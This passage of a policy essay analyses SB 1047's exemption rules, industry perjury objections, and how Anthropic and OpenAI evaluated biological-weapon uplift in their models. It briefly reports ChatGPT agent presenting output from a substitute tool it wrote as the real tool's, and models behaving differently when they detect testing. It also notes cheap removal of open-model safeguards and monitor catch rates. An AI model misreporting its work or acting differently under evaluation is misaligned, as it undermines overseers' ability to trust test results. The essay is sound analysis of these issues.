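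The rule on unreasonable exemptions gave some further protection. C had to consider foreseeable risks, and the danger of biological models was publicly known in 2024. But a risk counted as foreseeable only if others, such as the developer of a comparable model, had already identified it, and C's model might have had few comparable predecessors. When Epoch AI searched for very large models in mid-2025, it found no publicly disclosed biology model trained with even 10^25 operations. A court could have accepted smaller biological models as comparable, or relied on federal guidance. If it had done neither, the first company to build such a model would have had the weakest duty to anticipate its dangers.

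The bill could have closed this gap by requiring the reference model to be at least as capable in every field relevant to a critical harm. C would then have had to find a harmless model at least as good at biology or test its own model after training. Those tests would have suited C much better than the comparison, because experts would have tried to bring out the specific abilities that the bill listed.

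### How many developers would have used each route

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted in 2024 that most developers would be in B's position. He was writing about an earlier version of the bill, which had much the same two routes to an exemption. He expected perhaps three organisations to be training models that might be at least as strong as every existing exempt model. These organisations would have to take precautions and test their models, while everyone else could claim an exemption before training by pointing to a stronger exempt model.

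Greenblatt also expected exemptions to be common. He thought the first models above the threshold probably would not have hazardous capabilities, so even the leading developers would qualify after testing them. Once models became dangerous, every developer at that level would have to follow a safety protocol. He thought few developers would use a noncovered model as a reference, and gave the example of an expensive model trained mostly on a narrow subject. C fits that example, though Greenblatt presented it as a case in which the exemption would work as intended.

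His figure of three organisations is plausible. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run. The historical median was three. If the trend continued, there would be 11 such models in 2030, so the group required to do the full testing would have grown slowly.

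The number of models above the threshold was likely to grow much faster. Nobody has an exact count, because most leading developers do not publish enough information for a reliable estimate. Epoch's public estimates put at least three models above 10^26 operations:

- xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, both on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025;
- Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run.

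The true number is probably much higher. Epoch AI's 2026 data include no computing figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which score well above Grok 4. In 2025, Epoch projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projection for 2027 ranged from about 10 in the conservative scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one. Epoch counted models built from the same training run as a single model, which roughly matches the bill's treatment of derivatives.

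Some of these models would have fallen below the $100 million cost threshold. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cited a rough calculation by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in early 2024, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, found that AI chip performance per dollar had grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in mid-2024 and cloud prices fell at the same rate, the same number of operations would cost about $37 million by the end of 2026. A developer could then use about 2.7 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered its model. Claude Opus 4 would have been close to the threshold even at mid-2025 prices.

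The leading developers would still have been covered, because Epoch AI also finds that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold each year. A reasonable guess is that by the end of 2026, between a handful and a few dozen models would have had to qualify for an exemption or face the full duties. If Greenblatt was right, most of these models' developers would have relied on tests that someone else had done.

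### What happens to B if A's exemption is overturned

Suppose B has trained and released its model, and a court then finds that A's exemption was unreasonable because A ignored a known weakness in its tests. Greenblatt raised this case, and the 5 June text did not settle it.

B has a good argument that it keeps its exemption. It had to make its determination before training, when nobody had challenged A's exemption. B could not inspect A's model or repeat A's tests without A's help. A rule that let developers rely on each other's exemptions would be of little use if they had to check each other's work.

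The Attorney General could answer that A never had a valid exemption, because A could not give the assurance that the bill's definition required. B would then have had no valid reference model and would have been in breach since it started training. The bill also provided that "reliance on an unreasonable limited duty exemption" did not relieve a developer of its obligations. The drafters probably had a developer's own exemption in mind, but the wording also covers B's reliance on A's.

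A court might have preferred a compromise that let B keep its exemption until it learned of the problem. This seems the fairest result, but it would have been awkward to apply because several of the duties had to be met before training. B could still write a protocol and test its model, but it could not protect a training run that had finished a year earlier. The rule for good-faith errors would not help either, since its 30 days would have run out long before.

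If the court decided that B had been in breach from the start, B could owe $12 million for a first violation. If the court counted the missing security measures, shutdown capability and protocol as three violations, B could owe up to $84 million, or 70 percent of what it spent on computing. Yet B's model might be harmless, since it is weaker than A's and a hazardous capability in A's model does not prove that B's has one.

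B's position would be worse if it had published its weights. It could meet its legal duty by switching off its own copies, but others would still have the copies they had downloaded, and any danger would remain.

A cautious developer could have reduced this risk by choosing the weakest exempt model that was still clearly stronger than its own. Almost every developer would naturally have chosen the most capable exempt model, since it is the easiest to be weaker than. But that model is also likely to be the closest to having a hazardous capability, so its exemption is the most likely to be wrong. If 20 developers relied on it and its tests were flawed, all 21 exemptions would be in doubt.

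### How small increases in danger could add up

Later exemptions also depended on earlier ones, because the June definition of a hazardous capability made every exempt model part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Suppose a group needs 100 weeks of skilled work to make a particular biological weapon without any covered model. Courts treat a saving of 20 percent as "significant", and developers keep a safety margin of 5 percentage points, so a model qualifies if it saves less than 15 percent. These numbers are invented. Each new model cuts the work that remains by 10 percent, so after *n* exempt models the attack takes

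100 × 0.9^*n* weeks.

| Exempt models so far | Weeks needed | Saving from the latest model | Saving from all models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 81 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 73 | 10% | 27% |
| 7 | 48 | 10% | 52% |
| 10 | 35 | 10% | 65% |

Every model in the table qualifies under the June definition, because each saves only 10 percent compared with the one before it. Under the earlier definition, the second model would already have failed, because developers would have compared it with a world that had no covered models. Its 19 percent saving would have been too close to the limit.

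A model would count as a step only if it gave an attacker more help than every earlier exempt model. If B's model gave less help than A's, it would not change the table. But if three leading organisations each released two models a year that counted as steps, there would be six steps after one year, and the attack would then take 53 weeks.

Under the June comparison, a model that added nothing to what attackers already had could still qualify for the exemption. But the June definition limited only how much help each exempt model could add, while the earlier one had limited how much exempt models could give in total. Even the earlier limit would have loosened somewhat, because both versions included noncovered models in the baseline, and those models would also have improved.

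The moving baseline also means that A's mistake could harm a developer that did all its own testing. Suppose A's model is the first in the table and a rival's is the second. The rival tests its model properly and finds a saving of 10 percent. If a court then overturns A's exemption, A's model drops out of the baseline, the rival's saving rises to 19 percent, and the rival no longer qualifies even though its model has not changed.

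The legislature could have prevented this by measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date. Without regular updates, this baseline would eventually have brought back the problem that the June amendment solved. The Frontier Model Division might have recommended a date in its guidance but could not have overridden the statute's definition.

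## Industry's objections to certifying safety under penalty of perjury

To get an exemption, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that its model was safe. Critics of SB 1047 argued that no sensible company would do so. They said nobody could show that a general-purpose model would never help cause a catastrophe, especially after strangers had modified it. They also warned that someone might go to prison if the certification turned out to be wrong.

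### The objection that nobody can prove a negative

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made this argument the week the bill was introduced. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he imagined a hacker with poor English who wants to break into a wastewater treatment plant. The hacker tells a language model that he is the plant's IT director and needs every employee to reset their password. The model writes a polished email, and the hacker adds a malicious link and fakes the sender's address. Ball tried the request on GPT-4, and it produced the email. He asked how a developer could rule out this kind of help when the request looks just like an honest one and the damage depends on how well each plant guards against phishing.

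Ball also compared AI developers to computer makers. He wrote that Apple cannot guarantee that nobody will use a MacBook to cause serious harm, since every cybercrime requires a computer. In an email that the blog Marginal Revolution published in April, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple if they had had to give such a guarantee and risk jail.

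Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, made a similar comparison in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), which he submitted to the bill's authors on 29 April. He argued that the maker of a word processor, calculator or web browser cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it, and neither can the maker of a model. He said that if the law held the makers of such tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them.

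Trade groups raised similar objections. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) called the certainty needed for a certificate "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objected that developers would have to imagine everything that any user of any app built on their model might do. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, which addresses a later version of the bill, criticized making developers sign a forward-looking statement with no limit in time or application.

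### What the bill asked developers to show

To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability or, from 5 June, give reasonable assurance, defined as less than certainty. Neither standard required a guarantee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that this definition had already been published when a group of Caltech researchers objected that developers could not possibly prove their models safe.

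Critics who wrote before June had the better case, because excluding a possibility sounds close to proving a negative. Ball quoted the phrase correctly in February but turned it into a "guarantee" in his April email. The Chamber of Progress had less excuse, because it quoted the June clause from "does not have a hazardous capability" onwards and left out the words just before, which asked only for reasonable assurance.

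The clause also covered a much narrower danger than misuse in general. In Ball's example, the email would have to contribute to a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage and would have been significantly more difficult without a covered model. His own demonstration suggests that the attack would not have been significantly more difficult, because GPT-4 was well below the bill's computing threshold. Ball himself wrote that the threshold might not apply to it. If a noncovered model could already write the email, a developer did not need to worry that its covered model could write it too.

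The comparison with computers is harder to dismiss. Cybercrime would be impossible without computers, so no manufacturer of the first computers could have passed the bill's original test. A tool that makes all skilled work easier will also make some crimes easier. The new baseline of 5 June eased this problem for models that only matched exempt models already on the market, but not for the first model to go well beyond them.

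### The remaining difficulty for open-weight models

It is hard to give even a reasonable degree of assurance about a model that other people can change. Howard returned to this problem in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (17 June 2024), using the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. When a researcher asked it about Taiwan or the detention of Uyghurs, it repeated the Chinese government's position. Dolphin, a version fine-tuned for about 0.03 percent as long as the original training took, gave very different answers.

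Assuming that computing use is proportional to time, the bill's 25 percent threshold for fine-tuning was more than 800 times the computing used in this case, so Qwen's developer would have remained responsible for the result. Howard concluded that nobody could release an open model above the bill's threshold for covered models if developers had to show that it was safe before release and anyone could then change its behaviour within hours.

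His example does not quite support that. Dolphin's makers probably changed what Qwen would say about Taiwan without having to teach it much that was new. This kind of fine-tuning is very good at removing refusals, and Brookings reports that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But the outside experts the bill required for testing can strip them too. If a model is still no help with a weapon, an attacker gains little by removing its safeguards.

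Testers cannot, however, reproduce every change that other people might make to a model in the years after its release. Someone could train it on specialised biological data, connect it to software that did not exist when it was released, or combine it with another model. The bill's definition of a post-training modification covered all of these changes. A developer that had published the model's weights could not take them back in response.

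The rule on unreasonable exemptions gave open developers some relief, because a risk counted against them only if someone had identified it by the time of release. Context Fund was therefore not quite right when it later described the exemption as a promise with no time limit. But to qualify, a developer still needed reasonable assurance about what the model could do after modification.

Open developers that failed to get the exemption could not rely on safeguards instead, as companies with closed models could. Howard observed that a developer can build safeguards into a system it runs, but not into a model it gives away. An open developer that could not show its model was harmless could therefore hardly show that its safeguards would hold.

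Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* warned that the bill might soon cover several benign models that nobody could legally release openly. While the exemption was in the bill, this warning was too pessimistic about weaker models, because their developers could have compared them with a stronger exempt model. It is more convincing for the most capable open model of its day, whose developer would have had nothing to compare it with. The closer that model came to a hazardous capability, the less room there was for error about what strangers could do with it. For that developer, the objection holds even though the bill said it did not require certainty.

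### The objection that a wrong prediction could mean prison

*Hyperdimensional* also raised the threat of prison in February. Ball, who told readers he was not a lawyer, wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, even if the developer had no part in the harm that followed. He later used the phishing email example in *The Orange County Register*, in a passage that the Chamber of Progress reprinted. He suggested there that the company behind the model might be investigated for perjury, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

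The startup accelerator Y Combinator took up the argument in June in a letter to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. According to Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), the firm argued that developers risked jail whenever somebody misused their products, because they had to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said publicly that month that the bill would impose civil and sometimes criminal liability on developers.

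Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He quoted Y Combinator's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" and called it a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, and that people already risk perjury charges when they apply for a driver's license or file a tax return. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he added, and neither are incorrect predictions about a model or the harms that result from it. He also complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had first asked Y Combinator for its views in 2023.

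Wiener's letter was less reliable on civil liability. In it, he told the firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. Brookings says that until the August amendments the Attorney General could also sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Developers did not risk prison for such negligence.

### What counts as perjury in California

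Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, a person commits perjury by willfully certifying as true, under penalty of perjury, a material matter they know to be false. A matter is material if it could influence the outcome of the proceeding or decision for which the statement is made. The Chamber of Progress noted that the maximum sentence is four years in prison.

Suppose an officer certifies before training that a planned model will be weaker than a named reference model, and it turns out stronger. That wrong prediction is not perjury. But if the officer had already seen a trial version beat the reference model and signed anyway, that could be perjury, even if nobody ever misused the model. The hacker's email to the treatment plant is irrelevant in either case because it was sent after the officer signed and is not evidence of what the officer knew at the time.

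Wiener's description of perjury as an "intentional lie" was slightly too narrow. Section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowingly false one. An officer who certified without qualification that a model had no hazardous capability, without having looked for one, might not be able to plead ignorance. The safe course was to describe the comparison or the tests and say how much confidence they justified. The bill allowed this because the certificate had to give the basis for the developer's determination and the June standard did not require certainty.

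Y Combinator was wrong about the perjury risk to a developer who investigated honestly and missed something, though one who signed without investigating would have had more reason to worry.

### The threat of prosecution

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) replied to Wiener on 2 August that he was "generally correct" about perjury, and that the precise standard in California was wilfulness together with knowledge of the facts. It objected to the yearly certificate, which had to describe a model's dangers. It argued that an officer would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face a criminal charge for leaving out a severe but unlikely consequence.

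This argument is legally weak, because the vaguer a statement is, the harder it is to prove that the signer knew it was false. The firm was more persuasive about how companies would react. It expected lawyers to advise clients to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial reporting that found analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain level.

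The same tactic would not have worked for an exemption certificate, because a developer that listed twenty ways its model might enable a catastrophe would have undermined its own claim that the model was harmless. A nervous developer would more likely have given up on the exemption and accepted the full duties, or not trained the model.

Brookings also reports a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against a developer. The bill reserved civil suits for state officials, but any of California's 58 elected district attorneys can prosecute perjury. If ten testers examine a model, nine might find nothing alarming while one writes to colleagues that it came uncomfortably close to helping with a pathogen. An officer who honestly agrees with the nine commits no crime by certifying the model. But after an attack, that message would give a prosecutor grounds to investigate,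 and the officer might spend years under suspicion before being cleared. A company that foresaw this might discourage its testers from putting their doubts in writing, which would be bad for safety.

This danger is real but probably small. Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even less often, because intent is so hard to prove. It says the penalty mainly stresses the need for truth, and suggests that deliberate lies about preventing mass casualties might deserve criminal punishment. But if prosecutions were so unlikely, the clause also deterred lying less than its supporters might have hoped.

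### Which certificate the critics attacked

Several critics wrote as if every developer had to certify that its model was safe. The Chamber of Progress said that "anyone" developing a covered model must affirm that the model is safe. A coalition of policy groups wrote in the *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) that the limited duty exemption would require developers to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models.

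This claim was wrong under every version of the bill. The February text said developers "shall" determine whether a model qualified for the exemption, but they could conclude that it did not and take on the full duties instead. From 16 April the bill said "may", so developers no longer had to make that determination before training. Ball described the alternative of taking on the full duties in February, though only to complain that it left models "under the thumb of the State of California". His April email did not mention it.

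After 16 April, the bill would have required every developer of an original covered model to sign a certificate under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed the exemption would have certified why its model qualified. Other developers would have signed a yearly certificate of compliance, in which they had to describe the model's dangers but not deny them. Before that date, a developer could avoid signing anything under penalty of perjury by not claiming that its model was safe.

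The table shows which of these certificates each critic addressed.

| Critic | Date in 2024 | Text in print | Certificate addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperdimensional | February | 7 February | Positive safety determination |
| CalChamber | 5 April | 20 March | Positive safety determination |
| Ball, email | April | A March or April text | Exemption, to judge by the wording |
| Howard, submission | 29 April | 16 April | Neither; objects to the full duties and civil penalties |
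| Howard, article | 17 June | 5 June | Neither; objects to showing safety before release |
| *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* | June | Probably 5 June | Exemption |
| Chamber of Progress | Undated | Quotes 5 June | Exemption |
| Y Combinator | By 21 June | 5 June or 20 June | Yearly compliance |
| Context Fund | July or later | 3 July | Yearly compliance, the exemption having gone |
| a16z | 2 August | 3 July | Yearly compliance |

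The objection about proving a negative applied mostly to the exemption, but the best-known complaints about prison were about the yearly certificate. Removing the exemption therefore could not satisfy Y Combinator or Andreessen Horowitz. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection abolished the exemption in June but kept a yearly certificate, and the argument about prison continued until the legislature dropped the perjury penalty in August.

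## Whether developers could be trusted to rule out dangerous capabilities

Industry critics thought an honest developer could never sign an exemption certificate, while some supporters of AI regulation worried that developers would sign too easily. The exemption could work only if tests could show that a model lacked a dangerous capability, and if developers admitted when the tests could not. In 2024 there was little evidence about either. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have published their attempts to rule out dangerous capabilities in their leading models, and a large laboratory trial has measured how much such models help beginners.

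### Disagreement among supporters of regulation

Mowshowitz was the exemption's warmest defender and valued it for sparing harmless models. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* he complained that people had "willfully misrepresented that clause over and over". That spring he thought he could give reasonable assurance about every model then available to the public, including GPT-4, even if attackers could bypass all their safeguards. He expected this to become impossible one day, which he thought was partly the point, because a developer that could no longer give the assurance should change what it was doing.

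Greenblatt also thought the exemption was a good way to aim the bill at dangerous models. He would have opposed the bill if courts were going to overturn exemptions for models as plainly safe as GPT-4. But he feared that developers would get away with claiming exemptions after testing their models badly. He could not tell whether enforcement would be too strict or too lax, because the bill let regulators and courts decide what counted as reasonable testing. He wanted to narrow what developers had to predict by counting only modifications that used less than 25 percent of the original computing power and methods invented within the next two years.

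In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil supported the bill but objected that a developer would not have violated it by claiming an exemption that was reasonable but mistaken. He preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Suppose an extra test costs $1 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1 percent to half a percent. The test is worth running because it prevents $5 million in expected harm. Under the bill, a developer could skip it without being held liable if nobody could show that a reasonable developer would have run it. Under strict liability, the developer would run it to save its own money. The incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Weil proposed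 larger punitive damages and compulsory insurance to deal with this. But he suggested requiring insurance for models that did not qualify for an exemption, so a developer that wrongly believed its model qualified would not have bought any.

TechEquity, a group that campaigns for technology to benefit everyone, argued in its AI principles that developers must prove their tools harmless, and that regulators and private individuals should be able to hold them accountable. In June 2024, the Assembly's privacy committee quoted these principles and an open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies warned that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Neither text mentions the exemption. TechEquity's principle could even support it, because the developer had to make the case for its model's safety. But the developer could act on that case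 before anyone else accepted it, and the employees' warning is a good reason to worry about that.

The bill's three sponsors still supported it in June, when the text included the exemption. They presumably found self-certification acceptable, or at least thought the bill was worth supporting despite it.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic has a voluntary policy much like the exemption. It requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for models that might have certain dangerous capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must also apply them if it has not determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The exemption similarly required that a model not come close to having a hazardous capability.

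Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the weapons threshold as a model's ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Before the release, it ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

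| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a multiple of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's multiple was 2.53, which was within the acceptable range. Anthropic still decided that this was too close to rule the capability out, although every participant's plan contained critical failures.

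The figures are less precise than they look. If the true averages could be anywhere within the ranges in the table, the multiple could be from about 1.3 to 6.3 for Opus 4 and from about 0.8 to 4.4 for Sonnet 4. The upper threshold, five times the internet group's score, would be 125 percent, which no plan could achieve. Anthropic's alternative threshold of 0.8 in "raw uplift" was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. With thresholds this high, the trial could hardly have shown that a model was dangerous, though it could help to clear one.

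Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results:

- In two long virology exercises, a score below 50 percent counted as evidence that a model lacked the capability, and one above 80 percent as evidence that it had it. Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 percent. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent, in the uncertain zone both times.
- Both models beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold was 27.
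- On a multiple-choice virology test, even the company's previous model had passed the experts' average of 22.1 percent, so the test could no longer help to clear anything.
- Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process. They thought Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

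Anthropic ruled the capability out for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was not certain that Opus 4 posed a severe risk. He described the danger as a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh becoming able to make a far more destructive weapon.

Anthropic then released Opus 4 with the stronger protections. Separate AI models, called classifiers, monitored its conversations and blocked information that could help with biological weapons. The company paid outside researchers to look for ways around the classifiers, and tightened security around Opus 4's weights. It said it might withdraw these measures if further study showed that the model did not need them.

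Opus 4 would probably have failed the 5 June standard. Its developer had said it could not rule out a dangerous capability, so it could not have given reasonable assurance that the model would not come close to having it. The bill might have covered Opus 4, since Epoch AI roughly estimates that its training took more than 10^26 operations, but the training may have cost too little for the bill to apply.

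Sonnet 4 had a better, though imperfect, claim to an exemption. Anthropic had run the planning trial on an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one it released. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical weapons analysis and ran no tests itself. The US agency that tested for nuclear risks gave the company only general findings. An exemption required assurance about every kind of critical harm. I think most lawyers would say that an officer could honestly have signed for Sonnet 4 only after explaining why its middling virology scores did not matter.

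### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's paper *ChatGPT agent* describes how the company tested whether the system had "High" capability in biology, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The results were mixed. When OpenAI asked models to correct faulty laboratory procedures, they all did worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about practical know-how that rarely appears in print, they all beat a scientist at the 80th percentile, though none did as well as the experts' consensus answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT agent ten hard questions that required searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.

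Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and other researchers, but that beginners would still need laboratory skills and good judgement. Some of its mistakes could have wasted months of a moderately experienced person's work.

The tests sometimes went wrong. During part of SecureBio's assessment, ChatGPT agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. In another exercise, it failed to run a biological design tool, wrote its own substitute, and presented the output as the real tool's. OpenAI disclosed both problems. A less careful developer could have taken the low scores as evidence of safety and put them in a certificate in good faith. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which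 makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

OpenAI found no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent had High capability but decided to treat it as if it did. Earlier models had been "on the cusp", and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. The bill's June baseline was weak against this kind of gradual increase.

Because of that decision, OpenAI added safeguards. It trained the model to refuse to help with biological weapons, monitored all the system's traffic, and banned users who tried to create biological threats. In a deliberately difficult test, the main monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous material. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that this was the first time OpenAI had relied on its safeguards, and not just on a lack of dangerous capabilities, to call a system safe. Under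 SB 1047, the same change would have moved a developer from the exemption to the full duties.

If the bill's threshold was similar to OpenAI's, ChatGPT agent would have failed the June standard. The earlier models probably would have failed too, because a model on the cusp of a capability has come close to it. The bill would then have denied exemptions to models that OpenAI still treated as below the threshold in its policy.

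OpenAI found dangerous cyberattack capabilities easier to rule out. None of the models it compared could break through either of two simulated networks, even with hints, and it placed ChatGPT agent below its High threshold. OpenAI warned that such results probably understate what a model can do, since better tools or prompting could improve them. But by August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI was treating new models as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

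In 2024, Greenblatt named GPT-5 as an example of a model that would probably be too weak to have hazardous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the company gave the reasoning version, released in August 2025, the same precautionary treatment as ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence that it was dangerous. Greenblatt may still have been right about the model. But he had expected exemptions to be common at this stage, and to claim one, a developer needed positive grounds for assurance, not just a lack of proof that its model was dangerous. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5's training used fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the bill would not have covered it.

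### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg questioned whether developers' tests showed how much models would help amateurs make biological weapons. Even with a plan for making a virus, attackers would have to grow cells, handle equipment and notice when an experiment was failing.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Each worked alone, without instructions or human help, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

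The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main question was how many people in each group would complete all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
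|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It had a higher success rate at growing cells, though the gap fell just short of statistical significance, and it finished that task about six days sooner. AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked.

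The models were least useful where the task depended on details. They often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, so their users asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced participants' chances or more than doubled them.

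The trial is good evidence that leading models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into capable virologists within two months. It suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have been more cautious than necessary. A developer with these results would have had a stronger case for an exemption than a developer relying on written plans. The case would still have been incomplete, because the trial left out teams, experienced biologists and models that outside experts had retrained for the work, and the bill's definition of a hazardous capability covered all of them.

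Such evidence also takes too long to gather. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4 and long after the bill's 30-day certification deadline would have passed. To run a trial like this before release, a developer would have had to hold back a finished model for months.

### How the developers' thresholds differed from the bill's

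Neither company was applying SB 1047, and failing a company's threshold would not automatically have meant failing the bill's.

| | Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for weapons | OpenAI's High threshold in biology | The bill's hazardous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic scientific or technical training | Novices | Anyone |
| Amount of help | Significant | Meaningful | Enough that the harm would be "significantly more difficult" without it |
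| Harm | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Severe biological harm | Mass casualties from such a weapon, or another critical harm |

The bill was stricter than Anthropic about who might use the model, since help that was useless to a beginner but valuable to a trained virologist could count as hazardous. It was more lenient about the harm, because a weapon that killed nobody would not have qualified, although Anthropic also concentrated on the worst outcomes, such as pandemics.

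The baseline probably mattered more. Anthropic compared its models with the tools available in 2023, a fixed date, whereas the bill's baseline would have moved as new models appeared.

In an earlier planning trial, the group using Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous model, scored 1.53 times as high as the internet group. If Sonnet 3.7 was noncovered or exempt, the bill would have allowed Opus 4 to be compared with it. Dividing Opus 4's 2.53 by 1.53 gives a ratio of only about 1.65, which looks much less alarming. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from separate rounds of testing, but it shows how a developer could have claimed an exemption for a model it could not clear under its own policy.

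If GPT-5 was trained with less than 10^26 operations, it was a noncovered model and therefore part of the baseline, even though OpenAI could not rule out that it was dangerous. A larger model that gave attackers the same help would have added nothing to what they already had, so its developer could have argued that it was exempt because a dangerous alternative was already on the market. That argument would largely depend on whether an attacker in this comparison could use GPT-5 without its safeguards, which is not specified in the text.

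### Models released in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. This may well be a better way to think about danger, but a developer either had an exemption or did not, so a certificate would still have needed the kind of yes-or-no answer that Anthropic now relied on less.

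In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as reaching its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. The company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

Opus 5.5 would have had little chance of an exemption unless its developer could show that noncovered or exempt models already gave attackers nearly as much help. The judgement on Mythos 5.2 would not have earned an exemption either. The bill did not distinguish between novel and known weapons, and a familiar pathogen can also cause mass casualties, so ruling out only the most advanced danger would not have been enough.

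### What this meant for weaker models

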